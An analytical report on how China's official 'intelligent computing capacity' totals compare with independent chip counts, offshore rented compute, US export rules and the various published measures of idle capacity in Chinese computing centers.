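# How wasteful local AI spending affects estimates of China's usable AI capacity

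## What China's official AI figures count

China measures its artificial intelligence (AI) capacity mainly by adding up the rated speeds of the AI chips installed in the country. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) publishes this total as "intelligent computing capacity" (智能算力). The total more than tripled between June 2025 and September 2026. Meanwhile, Chinese officials and state newspapers complained of computing centers without customers and of localities buying chips too weak for current models. Both accounts can be true because the total measures the equipment's potential speed rather than the work it does. This difference matters when using the total to judge how much advanced AI China can train or run, or how far it trails the United States.

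### Chips, centers and the two jobs they do

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. Manufacturers mount the chips on accelerator cards, put the cards into servers (often eight to a server) and stack the servers in racks. A computing center is the building that houses the racks, with its power supply, cooling and network. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, uses a threshold of only 500 AI cards for an AI computing center (智算中心) in its yearly survey of national computing power, *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025). MIIT counted 52 sites with more than 10,000 cards each in mid-2026, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026).

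The chips are used for training and inference. To train a model, they process large amounts of text or other data and adjust billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until the output improves. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Training a frontier model, one of the world's most capable, occupies thousands of powerful chips for weeks. Because these chips constantly exchange results, a slow connection or a failed chip can delay all the others. An inference request usually needs one server or a few.

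A small center can therefore be useful for inference even if it can't train a large foundation model. In *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a study of what AI computing centers can do for their users, CAICT says that training such a model requires a high-end cluster of 10,000 cards, with a speed measured in EFLOPS (the unit is explained below). It considers a center roughly a tenth as fast sufficient for inference, or for training and adjusting models of around ten billion parameters or fewer. The market research firm IDC estimated that inference made up 65 percent of the work of China's AI servers in 2024, in *中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* (2025), an assessment of the country's AI computing that it published with the server maker Inspur.

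Nominal capacity is the rated speed of all installed chips, whether or not anyone uses them. Effective capacity is the part of it that can do a given job, so China has a different effective capacity for each job. If a city opens a center with 300 PFLOPS of older chips, nominal capacity rises by 300 PFLOPS. Effective capacity for running small models may rise by nearly as much if the chips and their software suit the customers' models, but effective capacity for frontier training does not rise at all.

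### The official series

One EFLOPS, or exaflops, is a billion billion calculations per second. It equals 1,000 PFLOPS, the unit single centers usually use to report their capacity. These figures use the manufacturer's rated maximum speed, which real workloads do not reach.

MIIT announces its total at press conferences, lately once a quarter, and state media report it. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) gave the figure for June 2025. Later figures appeared in Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026), Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) and the CCTV News report. The newest figure comes from a briefing on 20 October 2026, which Xinhua covered in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026). A ministry release of 24 November, carried in Yicai's *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%*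 (2026), still gave the same number.

The National Data Administration (NDA) also publishes totals. Its figure for the end of 2025 matches MIIT's, and Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, gives it as 1.59 million PFLOPS (1,590 EFLOPS). The news report *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* gives the NDA's next figure as about 2,450 EFLOPS at the end of July 2026.

| Date | EFLOPS | Publisher | Reported by |
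|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | MIIT | Gu |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | MIIT, NDA | Xinhua, Gao |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | Xinhua Daily Telegraph |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | CCTV News |
| End of July 2026 | about 2,450 | NDA | *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | MIIT | Zhou and Zhao |

The NDA's July figure fits poorly with MIIT's figures. Taken at face value, it means that China added 265 EFLOPS in July and only 142 in August and September together. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), an opinion piece about the country's 500 computing centers, dates the same NDA figure to June, which would mean that the two agencies' figures for that month differ by 12 percent. Either way, the NDA probably counts somewhat more than MIIT does, so it is safer to leave the NDA figure out when calculating growth.

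MIIT's own figures also show an unusual jump in late 2025. The ministry reported 146 percent growth in the year to September 2026, which implies capacity of about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025 (own calculation: 2,592 divided by 2.46). If so, capacity rose by about 536 EFLOPS in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 292, 303 and 407 in the next three quarters. A rush to finish projects before the end of the year could explain the jump, as could a broader definition of what counts as capacity.

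*信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), MIIT's five-year plan for the information and communications industry, sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030. That is a sixfold increase from 1,590 in 2025, or growth of 44 percent a year. The target is a good deal less demanding than it sounds, because reaching it from the September 2026 level takes only 37 percent a year. At the pace of the past twelve months, China would get there in early 2028 (own calculations, assuming steady growth). Liu Wenqiang, vice president of the research institute CCID, expects a similar total of nearly 10,000 EFLOPS, with 85 percent of it used for inference, according to Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*.

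The plan's 13 headline indicators include intelligent computing capacity and the energy efficiency of new large data centers. None measures how much the chips are used, although the ministry asks later in the plan for better matching of supply to demand and a higher rate of use.

### Why 90 and 725 both describe 2024

A change of units makes comparisons with earlier years difficult. China had 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity at the end of 2024, according to the MIIT figures in China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025). IDC's figure for the same year is 725.3 EFLOPS, eight times as much. The ministry's own figure for June 2025 is 788 EFLOPS, which would be a ninefold rise in six months, more than any plausible delivery of chips could have produced.

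Part of the explanation is the number format. A chip can store each number in 32 bits (FP32) or, less precisely, in 16 (FP16). It calculates faster in FP16, which is accurate enough for most AI work. Nvidia rates its 2020 A100 chip at 312 trillion calculations per second in FP16 and 19.5 trillion in ordinary FP32, a ratio of 16. But the chip reaches 156 trillion in a reduced-precision format that Nvidia offers as a substitute for FP32, and compared with that, FP16 is only twice as fast. So no single factor converts an FP32 total into an FP16 one.

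The recent official figures are in FP16. Gao's article gives the total for the end of 2025 in FP16, and Xinhua's *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026), a report from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, does the same for the June 2026 figure of 2,185. It also reports growth of 177 percent over twelve months. Working back from that growth rate gives almost exactly 788, the figure for June 2025, so that figure must also be in FP16.

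The 90 EFLOPS figure almost certainly uses a different measure from the 1,590 EFLOPS announced for 2025. China Daily gives no format for the 90, but presents it as part of a total of 280 EFLOPS for all kinds of computing. CAICT reports MIIT's corresponding total for 2023 as 230 EFLOPS and labels it FP32. The two totals look like consecutive entries in one series, and both are below the government's earlier goal for 2025. That goal, as translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, was more than 300 EFLOPS in total, with 35 percent of it intelligent computing, or about 105 EFLOPS. Comparing the 1,590 with that 105 would suggest that China had reached fifteen times its goal, but much of the difference comes from the change of measure.

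The figures also differ in coverage. MIIT's older totals counted facilities, namely data centers, AI computing centers and supercomputing centers. IDC bases its total on sales, multiplying the accelerated servers in its market tracker by the FP16 ratings of their cards. CAICT has both a facility survey and a sales-based estimate, which sums six years of server shipments. Comparing its two totals is a rare way to isolate the effect of coverage. For 2023, the facility total was 230 EFLOPS and the shipment total was 435 EFLOPS, both in FP32. Shipments include machines in company server rooms that a facility survey can miss, but also machines that buyers have since switched off or never installed.

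These figures are not enough to work out how much of the eightfold gap for 2024 comes from format and how much from coverage, because the 2023 comparison includes ordinary servers as well as AI ones. The 90 EFLOPS figure belongs to a different series and should never be the starting point for a growth rate. IDC's 725 is closer to the current series, and MIIT's 788 half a year later is a plausible continuation of it. But early in 2025 IDC forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of that year, and the ministry announced 1,590, which is 53 percent more. Either Chinese buyers installed far more than IDC expected or the ministry now counts equipment that IDC leaves out. The EFLOPS figures are not enough to determine which, because the announcements do not list the chips behind the total.

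### Why local governments build

Much of the suspicion about the total concerns local centers, those built or financed by a city or provincial government or a company it owns. The 赛格大道 commentary gives the clearest account of why they multiply. Beijing wants China to be self-sufficient in computing power, and local officials have to show progress in a form their superiors can check. A computing center is ideal for this because it comes with an investment total, a rack count and a rating in PFLOPS, and its opening makes the news. Companies that might rent the chips look instead at the price of a card-hour (one chip for one hour), whether the cluster stays up, and the cost of generating a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A center can do well on the official measures and still be unattractive to these companies. On this account, racks sit empty because officials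 are doing what the system rewards.

The piece is opinion and cites no appraisal rules, but its examples suggest that the habit extends down to counties. They include tenders for 458 computing-center projects in 2024 and plans in a single Shandong county, Dong'e, for a center costing 1.5 billion yuan. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) similarly advertises 88.29 EFLOPS of total computing power and second place in a national index, but its opening doesn't mention how much of that power customers use. CAICT compiles a provincial ranking of this kind. Three of the ranking's 14 basic indicators are EFLOPS totals, and none is a rate of use. CAICT's own study of AI computing centers observes that use varies widely from site to site, and singles out those led by local governments or state-owned platforms as having more to prove.

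Xi Jinping has warned against the pattern at least twice. At a national conference on urban policy in July 2025, he asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder*, in The Korea Times, reports that he cautioned against blind competition and development that ignores local conditions during a visit to Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, on 16 October 2026. Weeks later, in a commentary on those remarks, *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School, wrote that "Building computing centers is not difficult; the difficulty lies in putting them to use." It said some centers built by local-government companies had bought mid- and low-end chips that could not keep up with large models, while advanced computing power stayed scarce.

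Xi's choice of Ulanqab makes it hard to read the second warning as a call to stop building. The city has cheap electricity, is close to Beijing and has attracted some of China's largest technology companies, and even 赛格大道 presents it as the example to follow. The complaint is about places that copy it without having those advantages. Local officials have also had encouragement to build. Between the two warnings, national capacity roughly tripled and MIIT published its plan to reach 9,800 EFLOPS, a numerical target of a kind missing from the speeches.

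Three figures commonly represent China's strength in AI: capacity, the number of models, and investment. Gu put the number of models at 1,509 in 2025. For investment, the government's planning commission has cited an estimate of 4 trillion yuan in new computing networks between 2026 and 2030. Local duplication can make each figure overstate what China can actually use for advanced AI, though not necessarily to the same degree.

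## Official computing totals checked against counts of chips

Subtracting waste from the official total assumes that the chips behind it exist. Outside researchers have estimated how many chips China has bought, smuggled in and made. For the end of 2025, their estimates are close to the ministry's figure and, if anything, somewhat above it.

### Converting EFLOPS into chips

The researchers count chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), which is each chip's rated speed divided by that of one Nvidia H100. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 0.989 PFLOPS in FP16, so one EFLOPS equals about 1,011 H100e. The official series converts as follows (own calculations).

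| Date | Official total (EFLOPS) | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 |

The figure of 1.6 million for the end of 2025 is in H100 equivalents. China had relatively few actual H100s and a great many weaker chips.

The conversion assumes that the official sum uses dense ratings. Since the A100, Nvidia's main AI chips have been able to skip half of the multiplications in a model whose parameters include zeros in a fixed pattern. Nvidia advertises a "sparse" rating for such models, double the dense one. Researchers normally use dense ratings because most models lack the pattern. The ministry's announcements don't specify which kind they use. If every rating in the sum were sparse, 1,590 EFLOPS would be only 0.8 million H100e. That is an extreme case, since much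 of China's capacity comes from Huawei, whose published ratings don't appear to include such a doubling. If Nvidia chips made up half of the real capacity and only their ratings were sparse, the total would be about 1.07 million H100e (own calculation).

Mistakes of this kind could easily get into the total because operators supply the numbers themselves. An operator who copied the highest number from a brochure, for example, would enter the sparse rating. According to a notice from Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (2025), MIIT's survey for 2024 gave companies a week to enter every computing center with more than 100 standard racks in an online register and update its figures. A standard rack means 2.5 kilowatts of power, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts, enough for roughly 200 H100s (own estimate, at about 10 kilowatts for a server with eight).

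MIIT is trying to rely less on such returns. In April 2026 it still listed full coverage by automated monitoring among its next steps, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet. A news digest, 0dev's *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS* (2026), reports that 1.45 million of the 2.45 million PFLOPS were connected to the national monitoring and scheduling platform in July. If that is right, about two-fifths of the capacity was still not connected.

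### ChinaTalk's count

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, the analyst Aqib Zakaria tried to count every chip that Chinese users had obtained by any route.

| How Chinese users got the chips | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
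| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| All | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal imports are the firmest of these numbers, since the sellers are public companies whose filings reveal much about their sales to China. The largest item is the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to stay within US export rules. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, but each has only 15 percent of an H100's rated speed, so together they add just 224,000 H100e. (The H20 is much better at inference than this suggests, because it has a lot of memory bandwidth.)

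For domestic chips, Zakaria relied on company reports and on data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic figure, with about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head comes next with 70,500 H100e, and eight smaller makers supply the rest. Zakaria doubted that these chips deliver their rated speed in practice.

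The smuggling figure is much weaker. For 2024, Zakaria used an estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The 2025 figure comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew each unknown quantity at random from a plausible range, repeated this 200,000 times and reported the spread of the results. The median was 240,000 H100e until news broke of an alleged smuggling plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro. Including that one case raised it to 312,000.

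Zakaria measured chips by their 8-bit speed, while the official total is in FP16, but this hardly affects the comparison. The H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in FP16, and so do most of the other chips on the list. An A100, for example, equals 0.315 H100e in either format.

Excluding remote access, Zakaria's count gives about 1.82 million H100e inside China, or roughly 1,800 EFLOPS. The official figure of 1,590 EFLOPS is 11 percent lower (own calculation), which is close for two figures that were produced so differently. The official figure would be expected to be lower because Zakaria counted chips that reached China, including any that have since burned out or are in a warehouse, while the ministry surveys working facilities and leaves out the smallest.

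The match is partly luck, though, since the three ranges add up to anywhere from 1.15 million to 3 million H100e. It is also unclear how many smuggled chips operators register. Selling them is legal in China, so operators have less reason to hide them, but if they registered none, the official total would be 18 percent above the legally imported and domestic chips combined. The survey could also have missed many chips and still reached 1,590 if it recorded Nvidia's at sparse ratings, because the two errors could cancel out.

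Even so, the chip count makes it unlikely that the ministry greatly overstated its total. If the ministry's figure were double the true one, China would have only 0.8 million H100e, well below even the sum of the count's low estimates. A companion article in ChinaTalk, which worked back from how much computing Chinese models need, also estimated about 2.8 million H100e, including remote access.

### Why Epoch AI's share for China is lower

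Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at "just over 5%" at the end of 2025, or a little over one million H100e out of about 20 million in Epoch's data. The estimate covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought openly. It leaves out smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese makers and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding these back closes most of the gap with ChinaTalk's higher estimate (own calculation, combining Epoch's smuggling estimate with ChinaTalk's other figures).

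| Chips included | Million H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Nvidia and AMD imports, and Huawei | 1.16 | 6% |
| Plus smaller Chinese makers | 1.37 | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 2.03 | 10% |
| Plus remote access | 3.05 | 15% |

The top row is not independent evidence for either estimate, since ChinaTalk took most of those numbers from Epoch.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One half of the method starts with chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips, most of them in two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch discounted these allegations somewhat, because some may be false or the chips may have gone elsewhere. It then assumed that about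 a quarter of all smuggling comes to light and scaled the figure up to about 530,000 H100e.

The other half starts with the gray market inside China. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers reporters had found by the volume each handles, added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, and got about 700,000. The halves agree fairly well, but they depend on guesses that are hard to test. The detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent, and Epoch based its central value partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch's total is higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 mainly because Epoch assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, which are about two and a half times as fast as an H100.

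Customs records offer another check. Epoch AI's collection *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, counting chips made there. This fits the table's third row well, although the periods may differ. Smuggling also leaves traces in trade data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

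The official total for the end of 2025 is about a fifth too low if we use Epoch's central estimate of smuggling. It is almost exactly right at the low end of Epoch's range, and at the high end it covers little more than half of the chips in the country. None of these estimates suggests that the ministry invented capacity.

### The doubling in late 2025

The level of the official total therefore looks sound, but its growth is harder to accept. The total doubled in the second half of 2025, an increase of about 811,000 H100e. The change of measure described earlier can't explain the doubling, because it had already happened by the first quarter of 2025. Digital China Summit (2025) reports that MIIT's figure for that quarter was 748 EFLOPS, far above the 90 EFLOPS for the end of 2024 and in line with the later numbers.

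China could have obtained just about enough chips to account for the doubling, but only if operators installed and registered nearly all of them immediately. On the generous assumption that half of the domestic chips in ChinaTalk's count came out in those six months, they would supply 452,000 H100e. Half of the year's smuggled chips would add 156,000 on ChinaTalk's figures or 240,000 on Epoch's. Legal imports had nearly stopped by then, because the United States began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025 and, after it relented in July, China itself restricted purchases. The total is between 610,000 and 690,000 H100e, or 75 to 85 percent of the official increase (own calculation). Buyers may also have installed H20s that arrived earlier in the year.

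The fourth-quarter jump of 536 EFLOPS is the hardest part to explain. It equals about 540,000 H100e, or 60 percent of all the domestic AI chips in ChinaTalk's count.

IDC's newer figures help separate real growth from the ministry's wider coverage. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* gives IDC's latest forecast for 2026 as 2,576.5 EFLOPS. The growth rate in the headline implies about 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025. That is about 334 EFLOPS above IDC's old forecast for 2025, which explains about 60 percent of the gap between the old forecast and the ministry's figure. The other 219 EFLOPS are capacity that only the ministry counts.

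Rack counts also point to wider coverage. According to CAICT, China had a little over 8.1 million standard racks in use at the end of 2023. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025) gives 10.85 million for June 2025, and Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the NDA's figure for the end of 2025 as 13.73 million. The count rose by about 2.75 million in the first year and a half and by 2.88 million in the next six months, which is about three times as fast.

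At 2.5 kilowatts each, the racks added in late 2025 amount to 7.2 gigawatts. The new AI chips would need perhaps 1 to 2 gigawatts of that (own estimate, from the power draw of Nvidia and Huawei servers). An increase this large and sudden looks more like a survey counting buildings it had missed before than like faster construction or a slight difference in how the two agencies define racks, though both may have contributed.

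The most likely explanation is that new chips account for most of the doubling and better coverage for the rest. If so, the total for the end of 2025 is more complete than the June total, and the growth rate between them is too high. The 146 percent growth that the ministry reported for the year to September 2026 would also be too high, because that period includes the fourth-quarter jump.

Growth in 2026 is harder to check because ChinaTalk's count doesn't extend that far. The ministry's total rose by another 1,002 EFLOPS in nine months, about a million H100e, and by September had already passed the level IDC expected for the whole year. The claim that the official total matches the number of chips applies to the end of 2025 and is only a reasonable guess for later dates.

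### The "6,000 times" claim

Some press reports have suggested that China has far more computing power than previously estimated. *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, an April 2026 South China Morning Post story carried by Malaysia's The Star, compares the official 1,882 EFLOPS with the total for China's machines on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Those machines add up to only about 0.3 EFLOPS, so the official figure is roughly 6,000 times higher. Chen's *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍* repeats the claim for Chinese readers.

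The ratio between the MIIT and Top500 totals is not evidence of hidden AI chips. Top500 scores are speeds that supercomputers reached on a test using 64-bit numbers, while MIIT adds up manufacturers' ratings for 16-bit numbers. The Top500 is also incomplete, because entry is voluntary, China has stopped submitting its most advanced machines, and commercial AI data centers in any country seldom take part.

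The newspaper story says the two figures are not directly comparable and estimates that 1,882 EFLOPS would be 120 to 230 EFLOPS by the Top500's standard. That amounts to dividing by 16 or 8, which still overstates the 64-bit performance of many of the chips in China. For example, Nvidia rates the H20 at 148 trillion calculations per second in FP16 but only about 1 trillion in 64-bit.

Researchers who estimated China's AI capacity by counting chips got roughly the same result as the ministry. The "current estimates" in the headline are not estimates of that capacity.

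### Chips outside China

The official total omits one large, publicly known pool of computing power, the chips that Chinese companies own or rent in other countries, because MIIT counts only facilities in China. This offshore compute grew because US export rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but seemed to allow renting them out. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised companies that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to its rules, as the law firm WilmerHale recounts in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

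Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is about 37,500 H100e. Alibaba and ByteDance use Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, where Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

Nobody has a firm total. ChinaTalk's figure of about a million H100e comes from another Monte Carlo simulation, which uses ranges for known projects and a multiplier for undiscovered ones. The biggest variable is a cluster for ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia.

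King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried instead to set upper and lower limits. The upper limit starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide since 2022. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves 16 million, and removing what American frontier labs use leaves about 11 million. After further sorting, King concluded that 9 million were available for rent. The lower limit, 670,000, comes from reported deals, and King thought the true figure was probably near it. The upper limit only measures how much was on the market, so it helps little in judging how much Chinese companies rented.

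Adding ChinaTalk's offshore estimate to the official total for the end of 2025 would raise it by 64 percent, and adding King's lower limit would raise it by 42 percent (own calculations). The official figure therefore understates the computing capacity Chinese developers can access. It also omits some of the best chips they use, such as the B200, which is far faster than anything Nvidia could legally sell in China or Huawei had produced in quantity by then.

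Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest models in Southeast Asia. Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could use offshore chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but this objection seems weak. The chips that constantly exchange results during training are in the same data center, and engineers in China only have to send the data and instructions and collect the finished model. China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle than the delay.

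A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 threatens this supply. Chips that a Chinese company wanted to own abroad already needed a license, because a 2023 requirement applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they are, as BIS confirmed in May (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The new rule extends the requirement to renting. Suppliers need a license if they know that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

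That unit is a chip's speed in trillions of calculations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For an H100, this is 989 times 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or 0.75 EFLOPS. Tencent's deal in Japan is about 50 times the limit. Splitting a contract among several sites doesn't necessarily avoid the limit, because it also applies to linked data centers that share work.

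The rule applies to chips already in place. Operators who serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or face restrictions on future exports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. BIS maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks that position.

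How much capacity Chinese companies will lose depends on how many licenses BIS grants and how well data centers check who owns their customers. If the companies lost all of the million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates, the computing power they can access would fall 36 percent, from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e, but MIIT's total would not change.

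## What the figures on idle capacity measure

Most of the chips in China's official total exist, but many may be doing little work. Published figures for the unused share range from 29 to 80 percent. They differ partly because some count empty racks while others count unused hours or slow chips, and partly because most cover only some of the country's computing centers. None measures whole-fleet utilization, the share of all AI chips in China that are working at a given moment.

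### Five rates for one center

"Utilization" has at least five meanings in the industry, as 心智观察所 (2026) explains in *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生*, a commentary that rejects the idea of a general computing surplus in China.

Rack occupancy (上架率) is the share of racks that hold equipment. The power-on rate is the share of installed machines that are running. Chip utilization is how busy the chips are, which monitoring software usually reports as the share of time a chip is executing something. A chip waiting for results from other chips can count as busy, so a badly connected cluster can show high chip utilization while it trains a model slowly.

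Measuring useful training throughput reveals that kind of loss. CAICT uses model FLOPS utilization (MFU), the number of calculations a training run needs divided by the number the chips could do in the same time at their rated speed. If chips rated at 1,000 PFLOPS perform the model's calculations at 400 PFLOPS, MFU is 40 percent. Much of the remaining capacity is lost while the cluster exchanges data, recovers from failures and saves copies of the half-trained model. CAICT found that clusters generally have low MFU and that 40 to 50 percent counts as good, though a few operators have exceeded 50 percent under special conditions.

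Commercial utilization is the share of capacity that brings in orders and revenue.

Imagine a center with room for 100 racks and with 1,200 installed chips. Its five rates could look like this.

| Measure | Situation in the center | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rack occupancy | 75 of 100 racks hold equipment | 75% |
| Power-on rate | 960 of 1,200 chips are running | 80% |
| Commercial utilization | Customers rent 480 of 1,200 chips | 40% |
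| Chip utilization | 360 of 1,200 chips are busy on average | 30% |
| Useful training throughput | The busy chips reach an MFU of 40%, equal to 144 chips at full rated speed | 12% of installed speed |

The mayor could announce that the center is 75 percent full and a reporter could write that 70 percent of its chips are idle, both truthfully. Even "chip utilization" is ambiguous, since the 360 busy chips are 30 percent of those installed but 75 percent of those that customers rent. MIIT's capacity total would include all 1,200 chips at full rated speed.

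The rates don't always fall in this order. If one customer rents the whole center and then cancels its project, commercial utilization is 100 percent even though the chips sit idle. An internet company's private cluster can run day and night with no paying tenants.

Figures for real centers are just as hard to interpret. Global Times reports utilization of more than 80 percent at a 150-PFLOPS center in Lichuan, a small city in Hubei. CAICT seems to give the same figure but calls it a fill rate (填充率), which may mean only that the center has assigned that much capacity to customers. 心智观察所 recounts a *Science and Technology Daily* report on a center in western China with about 1,000 chips. Fewer than half of its racks held equipment, the installed servers ran at less than 30 percent utilization, and the center cost over 30 million yuan a year to run. If its planners meant to fill every rack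 with similar servers, it was using less than 15 percent of the planned capacity (own calculation).

The most commonly quoted national figures use several of these measures. The chip numbers in the table are this report's own calculations, explained in the discussion of card-hours.

| Figure | Period | Measure | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 80% unused | Early 2025 | Not stated | Newly built computing resources |
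| 71.4% filled | June 2026 | Rack occupancy | Computing facilities of all kinds |
| 20–30% used | Mid-2025 | "Load", not defined | Some data centers |
| About 30% used | 2025–26 | Not stated, or load times efficiency | AI computing centers |
| 32% used | First half of 2024 | Card-hours | About 389,000 chips |
| 36.8% used | 2025 | Card-hours | About 434,000 chips |

### How "80 percent unused" changed its meaning

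The 80 percent figure reached a wide audience through JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report on AI competition between the United States and China. The report states that "as many as 80 percent of China's data centers may be sitting idle." For this claim, it cites only a March 2025 MIT Technology Review article by Caiwei Chen, which relayed reports from two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. Those reports concerned newly built computing resources. By May 2026, an upper estimate for new capacity was being applied to all of China's data centers, including those that host websites or store company records.

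The explanation for the idleness also changed. Chen described centers that had chips but too few customers, while JPMorganChase attributes the idleness to China's difficulty producing enough advanced AI servers, which suggests finished buildings waiting for equipment. That is hard to reconcile with the ministry's figure that 71.4 percent of racks hold equipment.

An idle rate of 80 percent is also hard to reconcile with electricity use. JPMorganChase's own report puts China's installed data center capacity at 31.9 gigawatts. If 80 percent of that were idle, the remaining 6.4 gigawatts could use at most 56 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 78 billion with a generous 40 percent extra for cooling (own calculation). China's computing centers used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to 心智观察所. Idle servers draw some power, so this doesn't prove that the supposedly idle centers were doing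 useful work, but buildings without servers would draw almost none.

心智观察所 objects that the 80 percent figure mixes conventional hosting, cloud computing and supercomputing with centers built for AI. The objection is right about JPMorganChase's wording but weaker against the earlier Chinese reports that Chen relayed, because new computing resources in China at that time were largely for AI. Those reports gave only a ceiling, "up to 80 percent", with no stated measure and no list of centers. The figure may well have been true of some places in early 2025, but it can't support a national estimate. 心智观察所 accepts that many local centers are underused but doesn't treat the figure as a national estimate either.

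### Filled racks are not busy chips

The 71.4 percent figure has a much clearer origin. Xie Cun, who heads MIIT's Information and Communications Administration, announced it on 20 July 2026 as the overall rack occupancy of the country's computing facilities, according to Xinhua's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026). Xie gave it alongside the total for AI chips, so it is easy to mistake for the share of those chips in use. Global Times' English report makes this mistake more likely by translating rack occupancy as "overall utilization rate."

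The figure covers ordinary data centers as well as AI centers and, like the capacity total, probably comes from operators' own reports. For a national survey in 2025, Shanghai's economy and informatization commission asked operators of both general-purpose and AI facilities for data that included rack occupancy and the number of chips. The commission warned operators against false reporting and made them responsible for accuracy. But an operator can correctly count the equipment in its racks without knowing how heavily tenants use their machines.

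China had 14.45 million standard racks in March 2026, according to *警惕算力泡沫：万亿投资，七成空转* (科技四少, 2026), a commentary arguing that China has a computing bubble. At 71.4 percent occupancy, about 4.1 million of them would be empty (own calculation). Empty racks may be a serious waste of buildings and grid connections, but they hold no chips, so they add nothing to the official AI total of 2,185 EFLOPS. Cutting that total by 28.6 percent to allow for them would therefore subtract capacity that was never counted.

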